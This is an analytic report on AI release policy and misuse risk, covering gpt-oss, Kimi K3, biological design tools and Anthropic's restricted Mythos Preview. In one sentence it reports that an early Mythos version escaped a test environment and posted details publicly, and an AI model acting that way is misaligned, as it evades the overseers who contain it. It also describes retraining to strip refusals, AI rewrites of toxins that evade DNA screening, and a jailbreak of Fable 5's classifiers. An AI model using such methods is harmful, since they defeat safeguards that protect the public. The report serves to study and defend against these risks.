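Another limitation probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was compared with rival open models. The researchers retrained only gpt-oss, so they compared its worst case with the ordinary performance of the others. Many of the differences were also small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. There is fairly good evidence that gpt-oss was not far ahead of other open models in August 2025, but weaker evidence about how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it.

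### Removing dangerous material before training

Refusal training teaches a model not to share dangerous knowledge but does not remove that knowledge, so a little retraining can bring it out. If the developer instead removes the dangerous documents before training, the model never learns their contents, and an attacker has to collect the material and train the model on it.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of such text, more than ten times as much as models with protections added after training. The researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities.

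OpenAI's experience was less encouraging. It filtered the training data for gpt-oss, especially for hazardous biological knowledge, and cut several biology datasets by about half. To test the effect of the cut, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut. After the same training to remove refusals, the two models did about equally well on biology. The cut therefore had no clear effect, perhaps because the remaining data covered much the same material.

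Filtering training data also doesn't prevent a model from using dangerous information supplied in its prompt, as O'Brien and colleagues found with their filtered models, and a model with a browser can search for that information. Filtering suits knowledge found in a limited set of documents, which is why some developers of biological models leave out data on dangerous viruses. It is harder to use against hacking, because much of what an attacker needs to know is ordinary programming.

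### Kimi K3: downloadable but hard to run

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi K2, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and first offered it as a hosted service. It published the weights on 27 July, according to SemiAnalysis. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, about 24 times as many as gpt-oss-120b. Moonshot AI's announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), ranks the model behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in overall performance.

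Neither Moonshot AI's announcement of *Kimi K3* nor the model card gives results for biological or cyber misuse, though the announcement gives them for programming, office work and vision. Neither document describes an attempt to retrain the model for harm, as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss. Moonshot left further details of its evaluations to a technical report. In the announcement, it warns of "excessive proactiveness", meaning that Kimi K3 may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when instructions are unclear. Moonshot advises users to set explicit limits in the model's instructions, but this does not address users who want the model to cause harm.

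Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the hosted version of Kimi K3 and published their results four days before the weights came out. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares the model with GLM-5.2, the strongest open model for hacking in June, and with the leading American models.

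| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Score for building working attacks on a browser component | 24% | 32% | Much higher |
| Flaws, out of 41, that the model used to run any code it chose | Not stated | 0 | 20 on average |

In one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone told it to and gave it initial access. The simulated network had no staff defending it and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result does not show that Kimi K3 could get past a well-run company's defenses. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this, so no retraining was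 needed to get around them.

Anyone with enough storage can download Kimi K3, but few can run it. The model uses only 104 billion of its weights for each token, but it may need different ones for the next, so the computer has to keep all of them in memory. At just over four bits each, the weights take up about 1.5 terabytes. gpt-oss-120b can run on a single AI chip, but Kimi K3's weights would fill nineteen of the same chips. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips, though fewer will do if speed matters less. Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB* records that one user got it working on 16.

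The hardware requirement changes who gains from the release. A government or large criminal group can rent or buy the machines, while a small charity that wants to keep its data private probably can't. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) therefore counts access to a model like Kimi K3 from the date when a group has both the weights and the means to run them.

Everyone else has to use a company that hosts the model. The host knows which model its customers are using, and Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could work with hosts to monitor misuse. This is weaker than the control a developer has over a closed model, because a banned customer can switch hosts or rent servers and install the model there. The protection will also shrink as chips become cheaper and people learn to compress the model.

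### How far open models trail closed ones

The gap between open and closed models determines how long defenders have before an ability found only in closed models becomes available without safeguards. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the gap was 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* later put it at 4 to 8 months.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) puts open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier at hacking. The gap was 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw, and longer attacks on simulated networks. GLM-5.2 (June 2026) matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on the short tasks, but only Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on the longer attacks.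 In its own tests, CAISI (2026) also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 at hacking.

AISI also compared costs at the developers' advertised prices. The table pairs each open model with the closed model it matched on the short tasks.

| Open model and its closed equivalent | Cost of a network attack using 100 million tokens | Cost per short task that both models always solved |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 | $46 and $85 | $6.12 and $15.17 |
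| DeepSeek V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 | $1.19 and $85 | $0.28 and $12.50 |

For the price of one long attempt with Opus 4.5, an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Those attempts would be worse, because V4-Pro did worse on the long attacks than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the best closed models for hacking even when it came out. But an attacker who needs to breach only one weakly defended company out of thousands may prefer many cheap attempts to a few good ones. Open models are not always cheap. Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, and *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* contrasts this pricing with R1's role as a cheap substitute.

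The figures are rough guides for planning. The true gap may be slightly smaller, because AISI did not try to get the most out of the open models. The gap could also grow. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded, and AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will match them as quickly. If the gap stayed at 4 to 7 months, an open model as good as those two would appear between August and November 2026. In July, Kimi K3 was still well behind the leading American models.

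### What attackers did with them

In a forecast covering the years to 2027, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that only the most capable states could fully exploit AI in advanced operations. It expected nearly everyone else, including most criminal groups, to use or adapt commercial and open-source models.

The agency reported something close to this on 24 November 2026. It had seen "a marked rise" in attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026), as attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. The attacks used familiar methods but were faster, cheaper and more persistent. Good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

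This is evidence that open models contribute to real attacks, but it does not show how much. Kapoor and colleagues could not find such evidence in 2024. Some attackers used resold access, so they might have managed without open models, though perhaps at greater cost and with more risk of losing their accounts. The marginal risk so far seems to come mainly from an increase in the number of attacks, and the most useful response is ordinary security work such as installing updates promptly.

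### What openness is worth

Open weights made much of this evidence possible. OpenAI could compare gpt-oss with R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking without asking its competitors for permission. Researchers can also repeat an experiment on an open-weight model years later, whereas developers regularly retire closed models. But weights alone do not reveal what a model learned from, so researchers who want to trace a bias to its source also need the training data.

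Local control can matter a great deal in medicine. On a test of realistic health conversations, gpt-oss-120b did nearly as well as o3, and OpenAI hoped it would help in countries where cost and privacy limit the use of AI. Organisations that run their own copy can also rely on it to stay the same, since no supplier can change or withdraw it. A closed developer's power to withdraw a model is very useful against criminals, but it is also a business risk for honest customers.

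Open models also reduce dependence on a few suppliers. If thousands of products use the same closed model, a single fault can affect all of them. Kapoor and colleagues expect such failures to be less severe with open models, because modified versions vary more. They expect less effect on competition among chip makers, since open models need the same chips. Open models help defenders too. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, used one after a breach of its systems.

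Some of these benefits do not require the newest and most capable model. A clinic that needs a private assistant can use gpt-oss, and many experiments on how models work need only a moderately capable model. Defenders are the hardest case because they may need a model as strong as the attackers', and that same model is the most dangerous to publish.

Meta, long the best-known American advocate of open weights, became more cautious. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (July 2024) that open models would be safer because more people could examine them. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta nevertheless released its 2025 open models without a public assessment against its own safety framework. Zuckerberg wrote in his July 2025 letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". OpenAI moved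 in the opposite direction, releasing gpt-oss less than a week later.

By 2026 the strongest open models were Chinese, and American businesses were using them. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026) describes a report by the Republican chairs of two US House committees. It gives Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples, and says companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good. The chairs consider this a security risk and warn that replacing the models later would take years. They want to bar the Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models as an alternative.

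The chairs' proposals address their main concern, which is that American companies will come to depend on Chinese technology. The proposals would do little about misuse, because rules for federal contractors don't stop a criminal from downloading Kimi K3. American open models as capable as the Chinese ones would be just as useful to criminals, unless their developers tested them as OpenAI tested gpt-oss and withheld any that failed.

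## Biological design tools and the papers that describe their risks

Biologists had to decide whether to withhold dangerous results years before AI developers did. In September 2011, Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands told a conference in Malta that his team had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin-Madison had done similar work.

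H5N1 rarely infected people and did not pass between them. But by January 2012 it had killed 340 of the 577 people with laboratory-confirmed infections, according to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*. The virologist Peter Palese thought the true death rate was lower, because the count left out people without symptoms.

### The H5N1 papers

The US government had funded both studies. Fouchier submitted a paper to *Science* and Kawaoka one to *Nature*, and the editors asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a federal advisory panel, to review them. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* points out that there was no precedent for withholding publicly funded results at that stage.

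The board, which could only advise, unanimously recommended in December 2011 that the journals remove the details needed to repeat the experiments, because it thought full publication would do more harm than good. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* describes a plan under which authorised researchers would still have received all the details.

In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. In March the board looked at revised versions of the papers and changed its advice, voting unanimously to publish one in full and 12 to 6 to publish the other. Both papers came out that year, so nobody had to run the scheme for authorised researchers.

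The board had started its review after the experiments were finished and Fouchier had announced the result. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) describes how later policies moved review earlier. From March 2012, US agencies had to review proposals involving any of 15 pathogens and toxins if the work was likely to have one of seven effects, such as making a pathogen spread more easily. Under this rule, both H5N1 studies would have been reviewed before they were funded. A 2013 framework for H5N1 research added conditions, including that no safer experiment could answer the question and that the virus could arise naturally.

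In 2014, after accidents at government laboratories, the White House paused funding for some research on influenza, SARS and MERS. The health department resumed funding in December 2017 under a new review system. The expectation for publication also changed, from sharing results broadly in the 2013 framework to communicating them "responsibly" in the 2017 guidance.

These policies covered only government-funded research, and they depended on somebody recognising that a project needed review. The health department reviewed four proposals in seven years. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said their institutions did research that might create enhanced pandemic pathogens. Epstein thinks either the respondents misunderstood the definition or most of this research was not reviewed. An AI company that decides for itself whether its model has crossed a danger threshold could miss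 cases in the same way.

### The Paraphrase Project

The restricted access that the board proposed in 2011 came into use in 2025, for a study of AI and proteins. Proteins carry out most functions in living cells, and DNA contains the instructions for making them. Laboratories order custom DNA from specialist companies, which check the customer and use software to compare the order with known dangerous sequences.

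While preparing a workshop case study in late 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Bruce Wittmann, a Microsoft scientist, investigated whether AI design tools could rewrite a toxic protein so that it would probably still work but DNA companies' screening software would no longer recognise it. They started with the poison ricin. Two DNA companies ran thousands of the rewritten versions through their software, which missed them.

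*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) reports the larger study that followed. It covered 72 proteins, 62 of them toxins and 10 from viruses. The team generated about 76,000 variants and used software to predict which would keep the original protein's structure. They worked entirely on computers and made none of the proteins.

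The screening tools flagged nearly all the original proteins, but their results on the variants differed widely. One tool missed more than 75 per cent of the potential toxins. Another, from the defence contractor RTX BBN Technologies, caught almost none of 10,000 variants of one toxin, according to The Tech (2025). After the fix, the tools caught an average of 97 per cent of the variants most likely to work, according to the study's preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* (2024).

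That average depends on computer predictions of which variants would work. Nobody knows how many would really be toxic, so the study measures how well the software recognises suspicious designs, not how many usable weapons it would stop. Attempts to order dangerous proteins also seem to be very rare. James Diggans of the DNA company Twist Bioscience told reporters that "close to zero" people had tried, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*.

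The team borrowed coordinated disclosure from computer security:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Late 2023 | Horvitz and Wittmann find the flaw, and the main screening tools get a first fix within about two weeks |
| Next 10 months | The team works in confidence to test and extend the fix |
| About July 2024 | The team tells DNA companies worldwide through their industry consortium, which has more than 40 members |
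| December 2024 | A preprint appears without many of the details |
| October 2025 | *Science* publishes the paper |

The confidential phase lasted more than three times the 90 days then customary for software flaws, but the repair took up little of the total delay. Wittmann says in a Microsoft podcast that the team spent between a year and a half and nearly two years working out what to publish and how.

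Coordinated disclosure suited this case because a few organisations could fix the problem and were already connected through a consortium. The H5N1 papers, by contrast, described a danger that no software update could remove.

### Who can see the withheld data

Peer reviewers asked for sensitive details that the team had left out of its paper. Some of the experts the team had consulted wanted full openness so that other people could build defences, while others thought such information should never be shared. The team proposed tiered access, with the strictest conditions for the most hazardous material. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* says the journal formally endorsed this scheme, the first time a leading journal had done so as far as the company knows.

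The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, holds the data and code. Applicants state who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes confidentiality terms. Rejected applicants receive the reasons and can respond. IBBIS can declassify material once the risk falls, and the scheme provides for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes.

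The team decided what to restrict by asking how much each item would help someone who wanted to do harm, given that the design tools were already public. Developers apply the same marginal-risk test to open models. It let the team publish more than it had in the preprint.

The scheme addresses one complaint about OpenAI's GPT-2 partnerships, which was that the company chose who could study its own model. A researcher who wants to criticise the work does not have to ask Microsoft for access. IBBIS is not completely independent of the study, though, because its technical lead, Tessa Alexanian, is an author of the paper, and the project gave it an endowment to run the scheme permanently.

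The fix will need updating, since the design tools the paper tested were already two years old when it came out. Diggans wanted someone to repeat the study every six months. Alexanian expects AI to design proteins that look less and less like natural ones, which will make screening by resemblance harder. Alexanian also wants AI developers to warn the screening companies about new discoveries before publishing them.

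### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

Evo 2 is a model that predicts DNA sequences much as a language model predicts text. The Arc Institute, an American research organisation, released it in February 2025 after training it on 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA and RNA, from more than 128,000 genomes. The institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* announced a fully open release that included the weights, code and training data.

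Any precaution therefore had to come before the release. The makers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including people, animals and plants) out of the training data. According to Progress Educational Trust's *Evo 2 marks first year*, they did this to reduce potential misuse. A model trained without these genomes should be less able to help someone alter such a virus.

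The exclusion had the intended effect on the published model. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Evo 2 did poorly at predicting which genetic changes help or harm viruses that infect people. ESM3, a protein model, also performed noticeably worse on tests about viruses after its makers removed viral data.

The exclusion is much weaker against someone willing to train the model further. When some of the same researchers trained Evo 2 further on the kind of data its makers had left out, its predictions about human viruses improved. This result is limited, because predicting how a virus behaves is easier than designing one that works. Building one would also require making long stretches of DNA and getting them into living cells, which is slow and expensive.

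The exclusion was still worth making. The makers gave up little, and it stops casual users, who would need data, skill and computing power to restore the missing ability. But it can be reversed, and it protects least against the well-resourced groups that could do the most damage. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering made language models much harder to retrain, but they tested a different kind of model and a different ability, so their result is weak evidence of how long Evo 2's protection would last.

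Assessments of what such models can do also go out of date quickly. In April 2025, a National Academy of Sciences report found that current AI tools could not design a virus from scratch. That September, according to *ADAPT*, researchers published the first working genomes generated entirely by AI. The genomes were for viruses that infect bacteria, not people, and were similar enough to natural ones for some existing screening methods to recognise them. But they show how soon a developer's reasons for thinking an open release is safe can stop being true.

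### How many tools have safeguards

Evo 2's developers did more to safeguard their model than most developers of biological AI tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 such tools in which only 3 per cent (about 11) had any safeguard. The problem is smaller than this figure suggests, because many biological tools can do little harm and need no safeguard.

A second study in the same report rated 23 per cent of the highest-performing tools as having high potential for misuse. Of these, 61.5 per cent were fully open source, or about 14 per cent of the top tools. The ratings took account of how easy each tool was to obtain as well as what it could do, which helps explain why many of the high-risk tools were open. Some developers restrict access. Google DeepMind, for example, offers its protein designer AlphaProteo only to selected researchers.

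Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the data proposal, told Axios that there is no expert-backed guidance on which data are risky, so some developers make their best guess and voluntarily exclude viral data (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026).

### Proposals to control data and tools

Bloomfield and colleagues want to control biological data instead of relying on each developer's guess. They sort the data into five levels by what a model could learn from it.

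| Level | What a model could learn | Main condition for access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing of particular concern (the vast majority of data) | None |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect complex organisms | Managed access with records of use |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause pandemics in animals behave | Verified identity |
| 3 | How viruses that infect people spread and cause disease | Approval of the intended use |
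| 4 | How altered viruses become more dangerous than natural ones | Screening of the user in advance |

For the top two levels, researchers would run their programs on the data inside a secure computing environment, and only checked results could leave. The weights of any model trained on the most hazardous data would also have to stay inside. Limits on access to the data would therefore also limit the model's release.

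The proposal is meant to avoid the gaps in the policies that followed H5N1. It would cover privately funded scientists as well as those with government grants, and an independent board would write the rules. Scientists would get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal them.

The proposal's biggest limitation is that it covers only newly created data. Public databases already hold a lot of data on viruses, and anyone with Evo 2 can train it on that data. The proposal would do more to limit future models, provided that dangerous abilities depend on the restricted data. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that they would have to revise the levels if models learned the same abilities from ordinary sequences. Other countries would also have to adopt similar rules, because data moves easily across borders.

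In January 2026, NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposed controls on the tools themselves in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*. Access would depend on each tool's risk, and the framework sets out ways to check that users are legitimate. These controls would cover a dangerous tool built from unrestricted data, but only while its developer still controlled access. The two proposals therefore work best together. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) likewise concludes that no single layer of protection is enough.

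### The cost to vaccine and drug research

The data that could help someone make a virus more dangerous can also help researchers develop vaccines and treatments against it. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines how the five levels would have worked in the first weeks of that pandemic, when laboratories around the world needed data on a new human virus immediately and even a short wait for approval could have been harmful.

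Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak, and they want legitimate researchers to keep access at other times. The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards* says that an estimated 1 per cent of biological data would face restrictions, and that leaving out key viral data had not damaged the useful abilities of Evo 2 and ESM3.

The outbreak exemption is a good but incomplete reply, because somebody would have to declare the outbreak significant quickly, and much of the research that makes a fast vaccine possible happens years earlier. The 1 per cent figure is less reassuring than it sounds because it measures the amount of data, not its value. A team designing a vaccine against a human virus needs exactly the data that the upper levels restrict, and would want the ability that Evo 2 lacks.

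The speed of approvals would mostly determine how much the restrictions hamper this research. The precedent is discouraging, since committees at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to consider requests for human genetic data, and scientists find it difficult or impossible to appeal. A guaranteed deadline would help only if the reviewers had enough staff to meet it. Small laboratories would also need public money for secure computing, which Bloomfield and colleagues ask Congress to provide.

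Data controls could also make some research more open. If the data needed to restore a dangerous ability were hard to get, developers would have less reason to withhold a model's weights. A vaccine laboratory might then have to apply for some data, but it could download and adapt a model that its developer would otherwise have kept private.

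## Claude Mythos Preview: a model given to defenders first (2026)

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic shared the model only with organisations that maintain important software, and called this release Project Glasswing. It was trying to give defenders an advantage similar to the one in the Paraphrase Project, where the companies that could repair a flaw learned about it before the public did.

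### The terms of Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations got access to the model. They could use it only for cybersecurity, such as scanning their own and open-source code for flaws or attacking their own systems to test them.

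Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model. It also donated $4 million to open-source security, with $1.5 million going to the Apache Software Foundation and the rest to two projects through the Linux Foundation. Once the free use ran out, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

The model's hacking ability came from its general skill at coding and reasoning, so Anthropic had no obvious set of documents to leave out of the training data, whereas Evo 2's makers had been able to leave out viral genomes. Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview generally, but it wanted to offer models of the same class to all its users once it had safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to try these safeguards first on a less capable model. It also promised a public report within 90 days and suggested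 that an independent body might later take over such projects.

### A decision outside the safety policy

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states in a footnote that the company's frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require it to restrict Mythos Preview. Under the policy, Anthropic assessed risks from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. It withheld the model largely because of the model's hacking ability, which the company assessed separately.

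The policy would therefore have let Anthropic sell the model to everyone, which the company thought too dangerous. Anthropic restricted access on its own judgement, so the policy gave no test for when to end the restriction. Outsiders had only the company's promise to wait for strong enough safeguards, without a definition of "strong enough".

The policy did require Anthropic to publish a discussion of how a significantly more capable model changed its earlier risk assessment. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that the company missed its own deadline. The system card containing the discussion came out on 7 April, after many partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

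Anthropic's staff had used early versions since 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's systems. During this internal period, an early version posted details on public websites about its escape from a test environment.

### What AISI and Mozilla found

AISI tested Mythos Preview on the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that it later used to test Kimi K3. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It could not finish a second simulation, an attack on industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary computer systems it had to get through first.

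As in the Kimi K3 test, the network had no active defenders, so the result shows only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone had given it access.

A month later, AISI tested a newer version, which completed the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). In February, AISI had estimated that the hacking ability of leading models was doubling every 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat that trend by a wide margin, though nobody yet knew whether this was a faster trend or a single jump.

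In April, Mozilla released Firefox 150, a version of its web browser that fixed 271 security flaws found by Mythos Preview. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) rates 180 of them as high severity, meaning that normal use such as visiting a web page could trigger them. It rates another 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Including flaws from other sources, Mozilla fixed 423 that month, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. More than 100 people contributed code.

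The security expert Bruce Schneier called 271 "an extraordinary number". In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, Schneier (2026) quotes Mozilla's earlier figure of 22 security fixes from a scan with Opus 4.6. Comparing the two figures exaggerates the difference between the models, because Mozilla had also greatly improved the software it used to direct them and check their findings.

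An attacker usually has to combine several flaws to get through Firefox's layers of protection and take over someone's computer, so the 271 flaws were not 271 separate ways to do it. Mozilla generally rated flaws by the crashes they caused, without building attacks. Mozilla's logs show that the model repeatedly tried a route that an earlier change to the browser had closed.

The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that Mozilla had seen no flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found, but that flaws were now being found faster. Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, thinks the supply of flaws is finite and that defenders can "finally find them all". If he is right, a head start of a few months could make a program permanently safer, but if each new model finds another few hundred flaws, defenders will need a head start every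 time.

### Publicity and weaker models

Anthropic benefits when people believe its models are powerful. When it announced Mythos Preview, a debate began over whether the model would lead to much more hacking or was a normal improvement that Anthropic was hyping, according to Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026). OpenAI had also faced suspicion that it was hyping GPT-2.

The evidence came faster this time. Within weeks, a government institute had published its own tests and Mozilla had shipped hundreds of fixes. Mozilla worked closely with Anthropic, but its engineers had to reproduce and repair each flaw, which confirmed that the flaws were real. Some outsiders, including the software developer Simon Willison, immediately accepted the case for restricting the model (Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*). Anthropic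 may still have had a commercial motive. The restriction presumably cost it some sales but also brought it a lot of attention, and could have been both good marketing and a sensible precaution.

Another objection is that withholding the strongest model offers little protection because weaker models can find the same flaws. This is partly true. Mozilla had found serious flaws with public models before it got Mythos Preview, and Anthropic agrees that many public models can find large numbers of them.

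The difference was larger when models had to turn a flaw into a working attack. Opus 4.6 had done this with Firefox only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic then made a formal test from 50 groups of crashes in an old version of the browser and gave models five attempts at each group. Mythos Preview reliably picked out the most useful flaws and built attacks from them, which the older models did far less often. Almost all its successes used the same two flaws, but it still did best when Anthropic removed those flaws. The test left out Firefox's sandbox and other outer defences, so these were not complete attacks on the browser.

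A rival's model, GPT-5.5, was a closer substitute. It had also beaten AISI's trend, although the newer version of Mythos Preview outperformed it. By 12 June Anthropic was describing GPT-5.5 as widely available, so restricting Mythos Preview did less to keep this level of ability from the public than the length of the restriction suggests.

### Many flaws found, few patched

On 22 May, in an update also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare had found 400 of these, along with 1,600 less serious ones. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and it published figures for each stage between finding a flaw in them and fixing it.

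| Stage | High- or critical-severity flaws in open-source projects |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and this severe | 1,094 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 530 |
| Known to have a patch | 75 |

The 530 reports include some that maintainers had asked to receive unchecked. Only about one in seven of the reported flaws had a known patch. Anthropic said this was because many reports were recent, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and many maintainers were overloaded. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

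By 22 May, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws of all severities in 281 open-source projects and knew that 97 of the flaws, or 6 per cent, had been patched.

Companies fixed their own code much faster because they could pay staff instead of waiting for volunteers. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a public model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. In hindsight, the balance of Anthropic's original support looks wrong. It committed up to 25 times as much in free model use as in donations, but free use helps most with finding flaws, and open-source projects lacked people to check the reports and write the patches. Mythos Preview can write patches too, but somebody still has to review them.

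In a joint report covered by CyberScoop, the security organisations Cloud Security Alliance, SANS Institute and OWASP warned that defenders were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term. These groups expected attackers with AI to find and exploit flaws faster than organisations could patch them.

### From about 50 organisations to everyone

Anthropic widened the programme on 2 June to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access.

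In the same announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. It expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. Anthropic released a model of this class to the public on 9 June, a week after the announcement.

Anthropic offered the new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone, and separate AI systems called classifiers checked conversations for misuse. If a request seemed to involve hacking, biology, chemistry or copying the model's abilities, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead. This happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model without the cybersecurity restrictions, and at first only Glasswing partners could use it. Both cost $10 per million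 input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. A job that read 10 million tokens and wrote 1 million therefore cost $150, compared with $375 for Mythos Preview.

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that the public release came less than three months after Anthropic had found no existing safeguards sufficient. The company later explained that it had doubled the number of people working on the problem in the month before launch. Outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that would unlock a wide range of forbidden abilities, without finding one, though AISI made progress towards one in a brief test.

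The testing was substantial, and the fallback to a weaker model was more cautious than Anthropic's original plan. In April, it had said it would block clearly malicious requests and most requests to write attack code. Fable 5's classifiers also covered ambiguous requests, such as searching a program for flaws. But much of the testing must have been under way when Anthropic wrote on 2 June that strong enough safeguards did not exist. A company still waiting for its software suppliers to install patches would have had little warning that the release was a week away.

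### The suspension in June

Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The government acted under export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic had no quick way to check its customers' nationality, so it turned off both models for everyone.

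Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that the finding was narrow and that applying the same standard to every developer would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that weaker models could find the same flaws. In the one case where Fable 5 had shown how to exploit a flaw, every other model Anthropic tried could too.

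This is the marginal-risk argument again. It is convincing for this demonstration but does not show that other jailbreaks would be equally harmless. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon method more than 99 per cent of the time but also interrupted ordinary coding work more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

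The suspension was possible only because Anthropic had kept the weights. It withdrew the models from all customers the day the order arrived, whereas nobody could have withdrawn Kimi K3 after 27 July.

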